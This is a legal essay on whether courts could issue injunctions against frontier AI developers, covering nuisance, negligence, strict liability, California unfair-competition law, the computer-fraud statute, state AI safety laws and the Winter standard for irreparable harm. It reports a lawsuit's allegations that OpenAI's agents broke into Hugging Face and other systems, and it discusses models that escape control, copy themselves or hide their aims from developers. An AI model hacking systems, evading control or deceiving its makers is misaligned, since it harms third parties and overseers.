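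A court can stop a nuisance before it does damage, through a claim called anticipatory nuisance. The best precedent for a plaintiff suing an AI developer is probably *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). A company with state permits was burying toxic industrial waste above an abandoned coal mine in Illinois. Experts testified that the ground could subside, that chemicals could escape, and that some of them could explode. None of this had happened, but the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste because it thought a substantial injury was highly probable. Justice Ryan, concurring, would have accepted a lower probability when the potential harm is severe.

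California's courts have been less willing to act on fear. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), property owners beside an airport objected to jet fuel tanks they thought might explode. The appeals court held that fear of a future injury cannot by itself support a claim for private nuisance, the version of the tort that protects a landowner's use of her land. A developer would argue that the same rule should apply to public nuisance. The plaintiff could reply that the airport's neighbours had no evidence like the Hugging Face attack. According to Tom's Guide, the nonprofits allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with people's use of property, including computers. The interference with computers has already happened, so a court could find a present nuisance without predicting future harm. It would then have to decide whether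 a nuisance made up of break-ins justifies an order meant to prevent mass death.

Judges also disagree about whether a lawful product can be a nuisance at all. In 2021 the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it refused to extend nuisance law to making and selling lawful products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it poisoned children. The companies' knowledge was essential to that ruling, and an AI developer that has published warnings about its own technology can hardly deny knowing of the risk. However, lead paint was already poisoning children when the case was brought, whereas a suit to prevent an AI catastrophe would concern harm that had not yet happened.

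### Negligence

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of reasonable care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused her actual damage. The claim is incomplete until someone is hurt, so a driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody owes no damages.

Developers will argue that they owe no duty to a person they have not yet affected. In *Potter v. Firestone* (1993), the California Supreme Court let people who had drunk water contaminated by a tyre factory's waste, but had not developed cancer, seek the cost of medical check-ups. In most cases, though, it would let them recover for their fear of cancer only if they would more likely than not develop the disease. The *Potter* plaintiffs had already drunk the contaminated water, whereas nobody has had any contact with a model that a developer has yet to train.

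Courts can restrain a threatened tort before it causes damage, so the missing injury does not end the case. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer's conduct is unreasonable now and that injury will probably follow. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand gave the usual way to decide what is unreasonable. A defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

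B < P × L

Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of an accident that kills ten million people by 1 in 10,000. If we value each life at $10 million, the loss is $100 trillion, and the precaution is worth taking if it costs less than $10 billion. In theory, Hand's formula therefore favours the plaintiff when the harm is enormous. In court, she would have to prove the 1 in 10,000 reduction and name the precaution. For some dangers, such as a model that hides its aims from its makers, nobody knows of a precaution that reliably works.

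A plaintiff might say that the reasonable precaution is not to build the model. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has argued for using tort law to reduce catastrophic AI risk, thinks negligence works badly here. Judges and juries usually ask how carefully the defendant carried out an activity, and seldom whether the defendant should have done it at all.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

A few activities, including blasting and storing explosives, carry strict liability, which means the defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a book-length proposal to halt the development of superhuman AI, recommends strict liability for creating and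 operating highly general, capable and autonomous systems.

The argument is reasonable. On the first condition, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits' filing in San Francisco, alleges that developers know of no reliable method to control their systems. If that is true, reasonable care doesn't remove the danger. Using chatbots is common, but training frontier models isn't, because only a handful of companies do it.

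A developer would probably cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a railway car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the company that shipped it, because carelessness had apparently caused the leak and negligence law could deal with that. To argue this, the developer would have to claim that a careful company can make its models safe, which would be in tension with some of the developer's own public statements.

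A plaintiff faces two further difficulties. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out that foreseeability matters even in strict liability, which does not require fault. *A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) says that, to be liable, the owner must control the AI that does the harm or be able to control it. A company whose model has escaped might argue that it had lost control, but this defense seems weak, since the keeper of an escaped tiger is liable despite having lost control of it.

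Strict liability is a weak basis for an injunction because it doesn't make the activity unlawful. A demolition company may keep blasting as long as it pays for what it breaks. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists both injunctions and damages as remedies, but courts that shut down dangerous sites have usually done so by ruling them nuisances.

### Defective products

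Product liability covers harm from a defective design, a manufacturing error, or an inadequate warning. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is still uncertain. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) describes competing views on how liability standards should apply to AI, and whether they apply at all.

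Even if a chatbot is a product, a product liability claim suits a future catastrophe badly because it requires an injury. It also generally concerns products that the defendant has sold or distributed. A model still in training has not been distributed, and one that its developer uses only for internal research may never be. *A risk-based approach* adds that victims would struggle to prove the defect and that some risks emerge only after the AI reaches the market. A failure-to-warn claim would fit especially badly when the plaintiff's best evidence is the defendants' own repeated warnings.

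### Unfair competition and consumer protection

The nonprofits' suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which avoids several of these problems. The law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A court may enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in one, so the law by its terms covers future conduct. The normal remedies are an injunction and the return of money, and the plaintiff does not have to prove the completed damage that negligence requires.

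A private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. According to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, the nonprofits say they diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar theory for federal standing in the mifepristone case, but in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court accepted it for a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

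The plaintiff must still find something unlawful or unfair. To show that a practice is unlawful, she borrows a violation of another law and treats it as a violation of this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful:

- the recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- the development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
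- the deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers;
- the deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control.

Only hacking clearly matches an existing prohibition. No statute in force in California forbids a company to build a superintelligence, so a claim against building one would depend on public nuisance or the ban on "unfair" business practices. Under one of several tests for unfairness, California judges weigh the harm to the victim against the usefulness of the practice, which would require the court to consider the whole dispute about AI's risks and benefits.

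Other consumer laws give more power to public officials than to private plaintiffs. New York's attorney general can seek an order, including preliminary relief, against anyone who "is about to engage in" unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, according to bill text published by the New York State Senate. Private plaintiffs there can sue only over deceptive practices aimed at consumers (HSF Kramer, 2026). Even a successful deception claim would usually win only an order to stop the deception.

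The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power nationally. It can ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction against a company that is violating, or is about to violate, the laws it enforces. Those laws cover practices that are "likely to cause" substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This is one of the few federal provisions that fit a future harm, but only the Commission can use it. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission would ever try to halt development, since the Trump administration has so far declined to pursue large-scale AI regulation.

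### Breaking into computers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. It is a criminal statute, but anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can also sue for compensation and an injunction. The plaintiff usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, though a threat to public health or safety can suffice instead.

The victim must already have suffered the damage, so a person who fears a future hack cannot use the Act. There may be many eligible victims. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the nonprofits' complaint alleges an attempted hack of the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database.

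Proving intent would be harder. The Act punishes someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and OpenAI could say that none of its staff told the agents to attack anyone. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI did not discover the July attack until days afterwards, which supports their argument that the company could not control its models but weakens any claim that it meant to break in. But the law often treats people as intending what they know is practically certain to happen. If a developer kept running the same agents with the same safeguards after many break-ins, its intent would therefore be easier to prove than it was the first time.

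### Statutes about AI safety

If legislators had made it illegal to train a dangerous model, the plaintiff could skip most of this analysis. Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but only California's was in force in November 2026. None provides for a court order to stop the development of a model on the ground that it is dangerous.

| Law | Status | Who enforces it | Remedy |
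|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation; injunctions to protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
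| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Attorney general | Would have included injunctions |

SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek a fine against a developer that fails to do so.

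SB 53 does provide for preliminary injunctions to protect employees who assess or manage serious safety risks. If a developer retaliates against one of them for reporting a danger, a judge must grant appropriate relief on reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. This test is much easier to meet than *Winter*'s. The order might save the job of someone who would later testify against the company, but it would not stop the project she was worried about.

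A plaintiff could also try to enforce SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs base a claim under that law on violations of a federal banking statute, even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under the statute. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties but doesn't restrict other remedies, so a court might let a private plaintiff seek an order that makes a developer follow its own framework. If the framework promised to hold back a model until certain safeguards were ready, the order could keep the model back until then. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

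New York's law comes closer to a ban on development. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the costs. A company can comply by filing the statement and paying. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* also penalizes a developer that ignores its own framework. Under New York's Executive Law, the attorney general can also seek injunctions against repeated illegal acts, and she might combine that power with the new statute.

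The RAISE Act was stronger when New York legislators first passed it in 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) records its larger penalties of up to $10 million. The governor signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* confirms that private individuals cannot sue under the Illinois bill.

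The California Legislature passed such a prohibition in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 1047* would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. It would also have required them to report safety incidents and let the attorney general sue them and seek injunctions. A defendant would probably cite the veto as evidence that the state's elected officials considered this power and refused it, although courts usually give little weight to bills that did not become law.

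### Section 230, pre-emption and political questions

Besides the First Amendment, which matters most to the wording of an order, developers have three general defences.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of content that someone else provided, such as a user's post. A chatbot composes its own answers, and at a Supreme Court argument in 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not cover AI-generated text. The defence is weaker still against a claim about a model's training or escape, because the plaintiff isn't complaining about anything the developer published.

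Federal pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law, would be a strong defence if Congress had passed a statute on frontier AI. As of mid-November 2026, Congress had not regulated the technology. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports that the White House also tried to kill a transparency bill in Utah. But a president cannot pre-empt state law just by opposing it. Until Congress acts, a developer would have to argue that a state judge's order interferes with federal policy on national security or foreign affairs, which is possible but difficult without a statute.

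The political question doctrine, which OpenAI raised in *Hunt* and Judge Otake left undecided, may be the most serious of the three in federal court. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) the Supreme Court said that judges should stay out of a dispute if, among other things, they have no manageable standard for resolving it or would first have to make a policy choice that belongs to elected officials. Deciding how much extinction risk is acceptable sounds like a policy choice. But courts routinely weigh risks against benefits in nuisance cases between private parties. Federal judges split on the question in the climate cases. In 2009 the Second Circuit let the states' nuisance suit against the power companies go ahead, while a judge in Northern California ruled that a claim by Kivalina, an eroding Alaskan village, against oil and energy companies was a political question and dismissed it.

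In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court held that a judge may decline to apply the state's Unfair Competition Law when the remedy would require the court to decide complex economic policy. The defendants in the San Francisco nonprofits' case will probably cite this decision.

### Damages or an order to stop

Scholars who write about AI and tort law have mostly studied damages, which are supposed to make companies careful by threatening them with liability for the harm they cause. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI, and states that developers are almost certainly already liable for some kinds of harm. In a 2024 primer for the RAND Corporation, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey similarly warn that careless developers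 could face substantial liability under existing law, though nobody can yet be sure how courts will apply it.

Liability deters a company less when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1984 that a firm with $1 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $1 billion one, so it will take too little care. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil tries to solve this problem without stopping development. He would treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, and let juries add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer risked a much bigger one. Suppose an accident injures a few people, and the evidence shows that the same conduct had a one in a million chance of killing 100 million. At $10 million a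 life, the expected loss is $1 billion, which the developer would pay on top of the victims' compensation. He also suggests compulsory insurance.

Weil's method works only after a small accident has happened, and only if a court can estimate the odds of a large one. It also requires a change in the law, because juries can normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. However, a plaintiff seeking an injunction could use the same calculation as evidence that the developer's conduct is unreasonable.

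*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on the nuclear industry to argue for making developers strictly and exclusively liable for critical AI accidents, with a cap that makes the risk insurable. This would compensate the survivors of a large accident, but the developer would know in advance the most it could lose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers criminal liability without proof of intent for developers in Britain whose agents escape their control, by analogy with chemical leaks. It concedes that the threat of prosecution might not change much, because researchers are already trying to make their systems safe.

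Very little of this work asks when a judge should order a developer to stop. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, considers suits based on nuisance and on reckless endangerment, the crime of exposing others to a serious risk of death. He concludes that American law tends to stop conduct similar to what has already killed people, rather than conduct that only might, which leaves room to argue about how similar the conduct must be. *Keep the Future Human* recommends new legislation specifying when a court may enjoin the development of high-risk systems.

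## Irreparable harm before trial

A plaintiff who has standing and can point to a law that an AI developer is probably breaking must still show that she is likely to suffer irreparable harm while the case is pending. Some federal courts accepted a mere possibility of harm until the Supreme Court required likely harm in *Winter*, a case about the Navy's use of sonar.

### Sonar and whales

Active sonar sends out sound and picks up the echo. The Navy regards it as the only reliable way to find modern diesel-electric submarines, which can run almost silently. In February 2007 the Navy began a series of 14 training exercises off southern California, in waters that at least 37 species of marine mammals use. Conservation groups said the sound could deafen whales and give them decompression sickness. The Navy answered it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal.

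The Navy nevertheless predicted harm in its own study. By the appeals court's count, which appears in the opinions on Justia, it forecast 564 physical injuries and about 170,000 disturbances of the animals' behaviour. Of the injuries, 436 would be to a species of beaked whale that may have as few as 1,121 members off the west coast. The Navy said it had counted every beaked whale the sound reached as injured, to be cautious.

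The trial judge first banned the sonar. After the Ninth Circuit told her to narrow the ban, she replaced it with six restrictions. The Navy challenged two of them in the Supreme Court. One required ships to shut down their sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, where the Navy had accepted 200. The other required them to cut sonar power by 75 percent in water conditions that help submarines hide.

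Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a plaintiff with a strong legal case had to show only a "possibility" of irreparable harm. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices, called that too lenient and held that the harm must be likely. The stricter standard may not have mattered in the whales' case, since the trial judge had found harm to "a near certainty". But Roberts noted that she had made this finding about the exercises in general and had not reconsidered it in light of the four restrictions the Navy did not challenge, including one that kept sonar at least 12 miles from the coast. The plaintiffs needed to show what harm would remain with those restrictions in place.

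A plaintiff could have trouble getting a preliminary injunction against an AI developer because she has to show that harm is likely despite the precautions the developer already takes. Describing how dangerous the model would be without any precautions isn't enough.

The Navy won on the balance of hardships. Roberts weighed injury to an unknown number of the animals the plaintiffs watched and studied against the harm of deploying a fleet with poorly trained crews when potential adversaries had at least 300 of these submarines. He included the public interest in national defence in the same comparison and said the question was not close.

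The Ninth Circuit had called the Navy's fears about its training "speculative" because the Navy had never trained under the restrictions. Roberts replied that this is almost always true when a plaintiff asks a court to change what a defendant does. The Ninth Circuit had also said that the Navy could return to court if its training suffered, but Roberts answered that it might be too late by then.

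The Court required the plaintiffs to show that their harm was likely, but it let the Navy rely on a prediction about something that had not happened, probably because courts defer heavily to senior officers on military questions. Anyone who fears an AI catastrophe could make the same argument as the Navy, but no rule requires a judge to defer to a private plaintiff's experts.

Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Souter, dissented. The Navy expected to finish its full impact statement in January 2009, a month after the last exercise, so the plaintiffs would get the study they were suing for too late for it to affect the exercises. She also defended the sliding scale, under which a strong legal case can make up for a lower likelihood of harm. The Court had never rejected that approach, she wrote, "and I do not believe it does so today". She agreed that a remote possibility of harm is not enough,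 but thought that "a strong threat of irreparable injury before trial" is, and that the Navy's own figures showed such a threat.

### How bad, how permanent, how likely, how soon

The phrase "irreparable harm" makes it easy to confuse four properties of an injury: how severe it is, whether it can be undone, how likely it is, and how soon it will happen. A plaintiff can have overwhelming evidence of one and hardly any of another.

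In most commercial lawsuits, the parties argue about whether the harm can be undone, because a company can usually recover money for lost sales later. In a suit over mass death, nobody would dispute that the harm would be severe and irreversible. The developer would argue that the catastrophe is neither likely nor imminent.

A plaintiff who fears a severe harm must still show that it is likely. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Gambell* (1987), the Supreme Court said that environmental injury is often permanent and that courts will usually enjoin it if it is "sufficiently likely". Two Alaskan villages wanted to stop oil companies from exploring offshore because they feared it would harm the fish and game they lived on. The Court let the exploration continue because it was unlikely to harm those resources. An AI developer could compare training to exploration, and argue that a plaintiff who fears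 what customers will do with a model has not shown that training it will hurt anyone.

A plaintiff facing a small, imminent harm can therefore win an injunction where one facing an enormous, distant harm cannot. IYO, which makes devices for using computers without screens, sued OpenAI over its plan to use the name "io" for its own devices. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Barred From Using 'io' Name for Devices in Trademark Suit* (2026), the judge granted a temporary restraining order after IYO showed that its rival had a working prototype, and she granted a preliminary injunction in April 2026. Trademark plaintiffs have an advantage, since a federal statute presumes irreparable harm once they show that they will probably win. Still, a plaintiff trying to prevent a catastrophe would want evidence like the prototype. The nearest equivalent would be a finished model on the developer's computers,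 with test results showing that it can do what she fears.

The harm must also come from the conduct that the order would stop. The nonprofits in San Francisco want to freeze only future products. That freeze would not prevent an existing model from hacking another company next spring, so the risk of such an attack does little to justify it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face can help the nonprofits only as evidence of what later models may do.

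### The chance that it happens before judgment

Roberts relied on a treatise that requires the applicant to be likely to suffer irreparable harm "before a decision on the merits can be rendered". This restriction makes sense because the court can prevent later harm with a permanent injunction. But if a plaintiff fears a catastrophe at some unknown time in the next decade, the restriction excludes most of that risk from consideration.

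Assume, again only for the arithmetic, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, spread evenly so that each year carries the same risk if the world has got through the years before. The chance of getting through all ten years is 75 percent, so the chance of getting through one year is the tenth root of 0.75:

0.75^(1/10) ≈ 0.972, which leaves a risk of about 2.8 percent a year

If trial is eighteen months away, the exponent becomes 1.5 divided by 10:

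1 − 0.75^(0.15) ≈ 0.042, or about 4.2 percent

An eighteen-month wait for trial is realistic. Musk asked for his injunction against OpenAI in December 2024, three months after he first sued the company in federal court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). The jury ruled against him about seventeen months later, in May 2026.

The table shows the chance of a catastrophe before judgment under other assumptions.

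| Assumed risk, spread evenly | Trial in 6 months | Trial in 18 months | Trial in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent over ten years | 1.4 percent | 4.2 percent | 8.3 percent |
| 50 percent over ten years | 3.4 percent | 9.9 percent | 18.8 percent |
| 25 percent over three years | 4.7 percent | 13.4 percent | 25 percent |

*Winter* does not attach a number to "likely". In *Reilly v. City of Harrisburg* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, required the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is more likely than not. Every figure in the table falls short of that standard. If the risk is spread evenly over time, a plaintiff would have to prove a 99 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years to show a 50 percent chance within eighteen months, and hardly anyone claims the risk is that high.

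The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that the risk is spread evenly over time. If models become more dangerous as they become more capable, the risk is below 4.2 percent in the next eighteen months and higher later. A plaintiff who thinks the danger will peak when developers first let models build their successors might place most of the risk in the next two years. That would strengthen her case considerably, but she would need evidence for the timing as well as the danger.

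The judge can also reduce the risk of harm before judgment by expediting the trial, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers offered to do when she refused Musk's injunction (Fortune, 2025). In a catastrophe case, holding the trial after six months instead of eighteen would cut that risk from 4.2 percent to 1.4 percent. This would weaken the case for a preliminary injunction, but the plaintiff should probably still want an early trial, because a permanent injunction does not depend on what might happen before trial.

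It is odd that a slow court makes the harm more "likely" in the legal sense, and odder that a 25 percent chance of mass death counts as too small because it is spread over ten years. Some lawyers would answer that a judge should multiply the chance of the loss by its size, but that argument depends on how much of the sliding scale survived *Winter*.

### Steps that nobody can undo

A plaintiff has a better reply, which is to change what she calls the harm. A catastrophe might take years to unfold, but the event that makes it unavoidable could come much sooner. Two such events come up most often:

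- **Release of a model's weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Once a developer publishes them, strangers make copies, and no court can order all the copies back.
- **Loss of control.** A model might copy itself to computers that its developer does not run, or hide inside the developer's own systems in a way that nobody manages to reverse.

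If a developer would release a model's weights in month four of a lawsuit, and the resulting deaths would come in year six, a judgment in month eighteen would be too late to stop the release. Preliminary injunctions exist to prevent this, but the release by itself injures nobody. A judge who reads the treatise strictly will say that the plaintiff must *suffer* something before judgment, and that by then she will have suffered only an increase in risk.

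Environmental law offers some support for treating the step as the harm. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge in Boston, reasoned that when officials commit to a project without studying it, the added risk to the environment is itself a harm that an injunction can prevent, because a later order will rarely persuade them to change their decision. He made a similar point in *Winter*, where he voted to strike down the two restrictions but would have kept milder versions until the Navy finished its study. When an agency decides without the required information, he wrote, "much of the harm that NEPA seeks to prevent has already taken place". That argument depends on NEPA's purpose, so it does not easily apply to a private developer.

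Roberts also thought it relevant that *Winter* did not involve "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment", since the Navy had been using sonar there for decades. A plaintiff would surely quote this line, because training a model more capable than any before it is a new type of activity. But Roberts was again discussing NEPA, and he did not say that unknown effects would count as likely ones.

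The hardest precedent for this argument is *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, because it also concerned a release that people feared nobody could reverse. Alfalfa growers feared that it would contaminate their crops. The Department of Agriculture had lifted its controls on alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup. The trial judge found that the department had broken NEPA by acting before it finished a detailed environmental study, and that a farmer whose seed crop picked up the gene had no way to remove it. He cancelled the department's decision, barred it from lifting the controls even partly until it finished the study, and stopped almost all further planting (U.S. Supreme Court, 2010).

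The government did not appeal the finding that it had broken the law, so only the remedy was before the justices, as the law firm Dorsey (2010) explains. They reversed, 7–1. The growers had shown enough risk for standing, but they had not justified the injunction. Faegre Drinker (2010), another law firm, sets out the reasons:

1. If the department partly lifted the controls and the growers thought this unlawful, they could file a new lawsuit.
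2. Whether a partial lifting would hurt them at all would depend on its terms. The department might, for example, allow planting only far from their fields.
3. The ban on planting was too broad because it applied whatever the department decided to allow.

According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Monsanto Co. v. Geertson Seed Farms*, the Court added that the judge did not need to issue an injunction if cancelling the department's decision was enough to protect the growers.

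An AI developer would use all of this to argue that the plaintiff cannot show that the next model's release will hurt her, because she does not know what the model will be able to do or how the developer will safeguard it. The developer would add that she can come back to court when it announces a release.

For a release of weights, the weak point in the developer's argument is that the plaintiff may get no advance notice. In *Monsanto*, the department could not lift its controls in secret, and farmers need a season to grow a crop, so the growers would have had time to sue. A company can publish weights in an afternoon, and if it gives no warning, the plaintiff will have no later chance to ask a court to stop it. A judge who took this seriously might well order something much milder than a ban, such as 30 days' notice to the plaintiff before any release. That order would fit *Monsanto* well,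 and it would give the plaintiff the chance to sue that the growers had.

*Monsanto* applies much less well to loss of control. A developer doesn't decide to lose control of a model, so there would be no announced decision for the plaintiff to challenge in a second lawsuit. If the loss happens during training, even the developer may not find out until afterwards. The plaintiff's difficulty is proving that a particular developer will probably lose control of a model before trial, and that nobody will be able to regain it.

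The July 2026 attack makes it fairly easy to believe that some model will break out of a test environment within eighteen months. But although OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's computers, they did not put themselves permanently beyond control. The escapes that look likely are the kind people have been able to contain. A defendant's lawyer would rightly keep distinguishing these from an escape that nobody could contain, which has not yet happened.

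Suppose a plaintiff proves a 60 percent chance of an irreversible step before trial, and a 5 percent chance that the step leads to a catastrophe. If the judge accepts the step itself as the harm, the chance of harm is 60 percent, which is likely on any definition. If the judge counts only deaths, the chance is 3 percent, and part of that is the chance of deaths after judgment. The plaintiff will probably do best by persuading the judge to ask whether the court will still be able to protect her when it rules.

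### Waiting too long to sue

A plaintiff who waits a year to seek a preliminary injunction weakens her claim that she needs help immediately. In *Oakland Tribune v. Chronicle Publishing* (1985), a dispute between newspapers, the Ninth Circuit said that a long delay implies a lack of urgency. Other federal courts have counted delays of a few months, and sometimes weeks, against plaintiffs.

This puts people who fear AI in an awkward position. Experts and developers have warned publicly about catastrophic risk for years, so a defendant can ask why the plaintiff did nothing in 2023. But if she had sued then, the defendant would have said that the danger was too remote. The same problem arose on a smaller scale when Hunt let a summer pass without moving for the emergency order he wanted.

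A plaintiff accused of waiting too long to sue can argue that each new model is more dangerous than the last, and cite *Arc of California v. Douglas* (2014), where the Ninth Circuit held that delay means little when an injury is continuing and getting worse. She can also point to a recent event that changed the situation, as the nonprofits can with the attack on Hugging Face. They sued four months after it, which is already longer than a lawyer would like. Waiting for the perfect moment, such as an announcement that a developer has started training a particular model, is risky because the announcement may not come.

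### One user's account

In April 2026 a San Francisco judge issued an emergency order against an AI developer over a harm that had not yet happened. Jane Doe's former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and clients. According to Doe, he also used it to encode a death threat, and sent her a text that read "Who is going to kill you?" A criminal court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April he won his release because the state had taken too long to transfer him.

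Doe sued the next day and applied for a restraining order the day after that. Judge Harold Kahn granted one on 13 April. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI had to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on 6 May and give Doe's lawyers his chat logs by 17 April. She had asked for more, including warnings to other people his chats might threaten. Press coverage seems to have stopped in April, and it is unclear whether the judge extended the order on 6 May.

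Doe had evidence on every point where a catastrophe plaintiff would have only a forecast. She had months of messages from a man she could name, and police had already arrested him. His release that week explained why she needed an order then and had not sought one while he was in custody. California's test also uses a sliding scale, but courts still compare the harm each side is likely to suffer before trial.

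The order barely burdened OpenAI, since it covered one dangerous man's account for three weeks and the company had already suspended that account. Even so, OpenAI objected that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose would violate his right to free speech. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, pointed out in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the man was not a party and had no chance to speak for himself. An order that stops five companies from building anything new will raise many more constitutional objections.

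### When the developer has already stopped

OpenAI told Doe's lawyers that it had suspended the account before she sued. Her lawyers said the suspension was not enough. In August 2025 OpenAI's safety systems had flagged the same account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. The company upheld that decision on appeal, then reversed it the next day. "They can always reinstate it, just like they did before," one of the lawyers said, according to Hoodline (2026). OpenAI had also promised to keep the account suspended only "pending a full review". Judge Kahn issued the order despite the suspension.

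A developer that voluntarily stopped training its most capable models would similarly argue that there is nothing left to enjoin. Under federal law, to get the whole case dismissed on that ground, the developer must make it absolutely clear that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to start again, which is very hard to do. But to get an injunction, the plaintiff must still show a real danger that the conduct will start again, which under *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953) means more than a mere possibility. So a pause will rarely end the lawsuit, but it may well defeat the motion for a preliminary injunction.

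Much would depend on the terms of the pause. A pause that outlasts the trial removes nearly all the harm the plaintiff could suffer from new training before judgment. If the pause lasts six months and the wait is eighteen, a year of risk remains. On the earlier assumption of a 25 percent risk over ten years, the pause lowers the risk during the wait from 4.2 to 2.8 percent, if all the danger comes from the training that stopped. A judge would also want to know who in the company can end the pause, whether they have set any conditions for ending it, and whether they have kept similar promises before.

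A developer might worry that if it pauses voluntarily once, a judge will conclude that pausing does little harm and be more willing to order a pause later. The lower courts in *Winter* reasoned this way about the Navy, which had voluntarily shut down its sonar for whales in earlier exercises. Roberts rejected that reasoning, writing "Apparently no good deed goes unpunished," and accepted the Navy's explanation that the shutdowns had probably come at unimportant moments.

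The simplest way to settle the matter is a stipulation, a written agreement between the parties that the judge can sign and enforce. The developer would promise not to resume training before trial, or to give a month's notice before resuming, without having to admit that its models are dangerous. If it refused to sign, the judge would have a reason to doubt that the pause would last.

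## Weighing a small chance of an enormous loss

*Winter* requires the plaintiff to show that irreparable harm is likely, however large the harm would be. People often protect themselves against unlikely but ruinous losses, as a homeowner does when she buys fire insurance. Some judges and scholars have wanted courts to treat preliminary injunctions in much the same way, so that a larger potential loss could justify an injunction at a lower probability.

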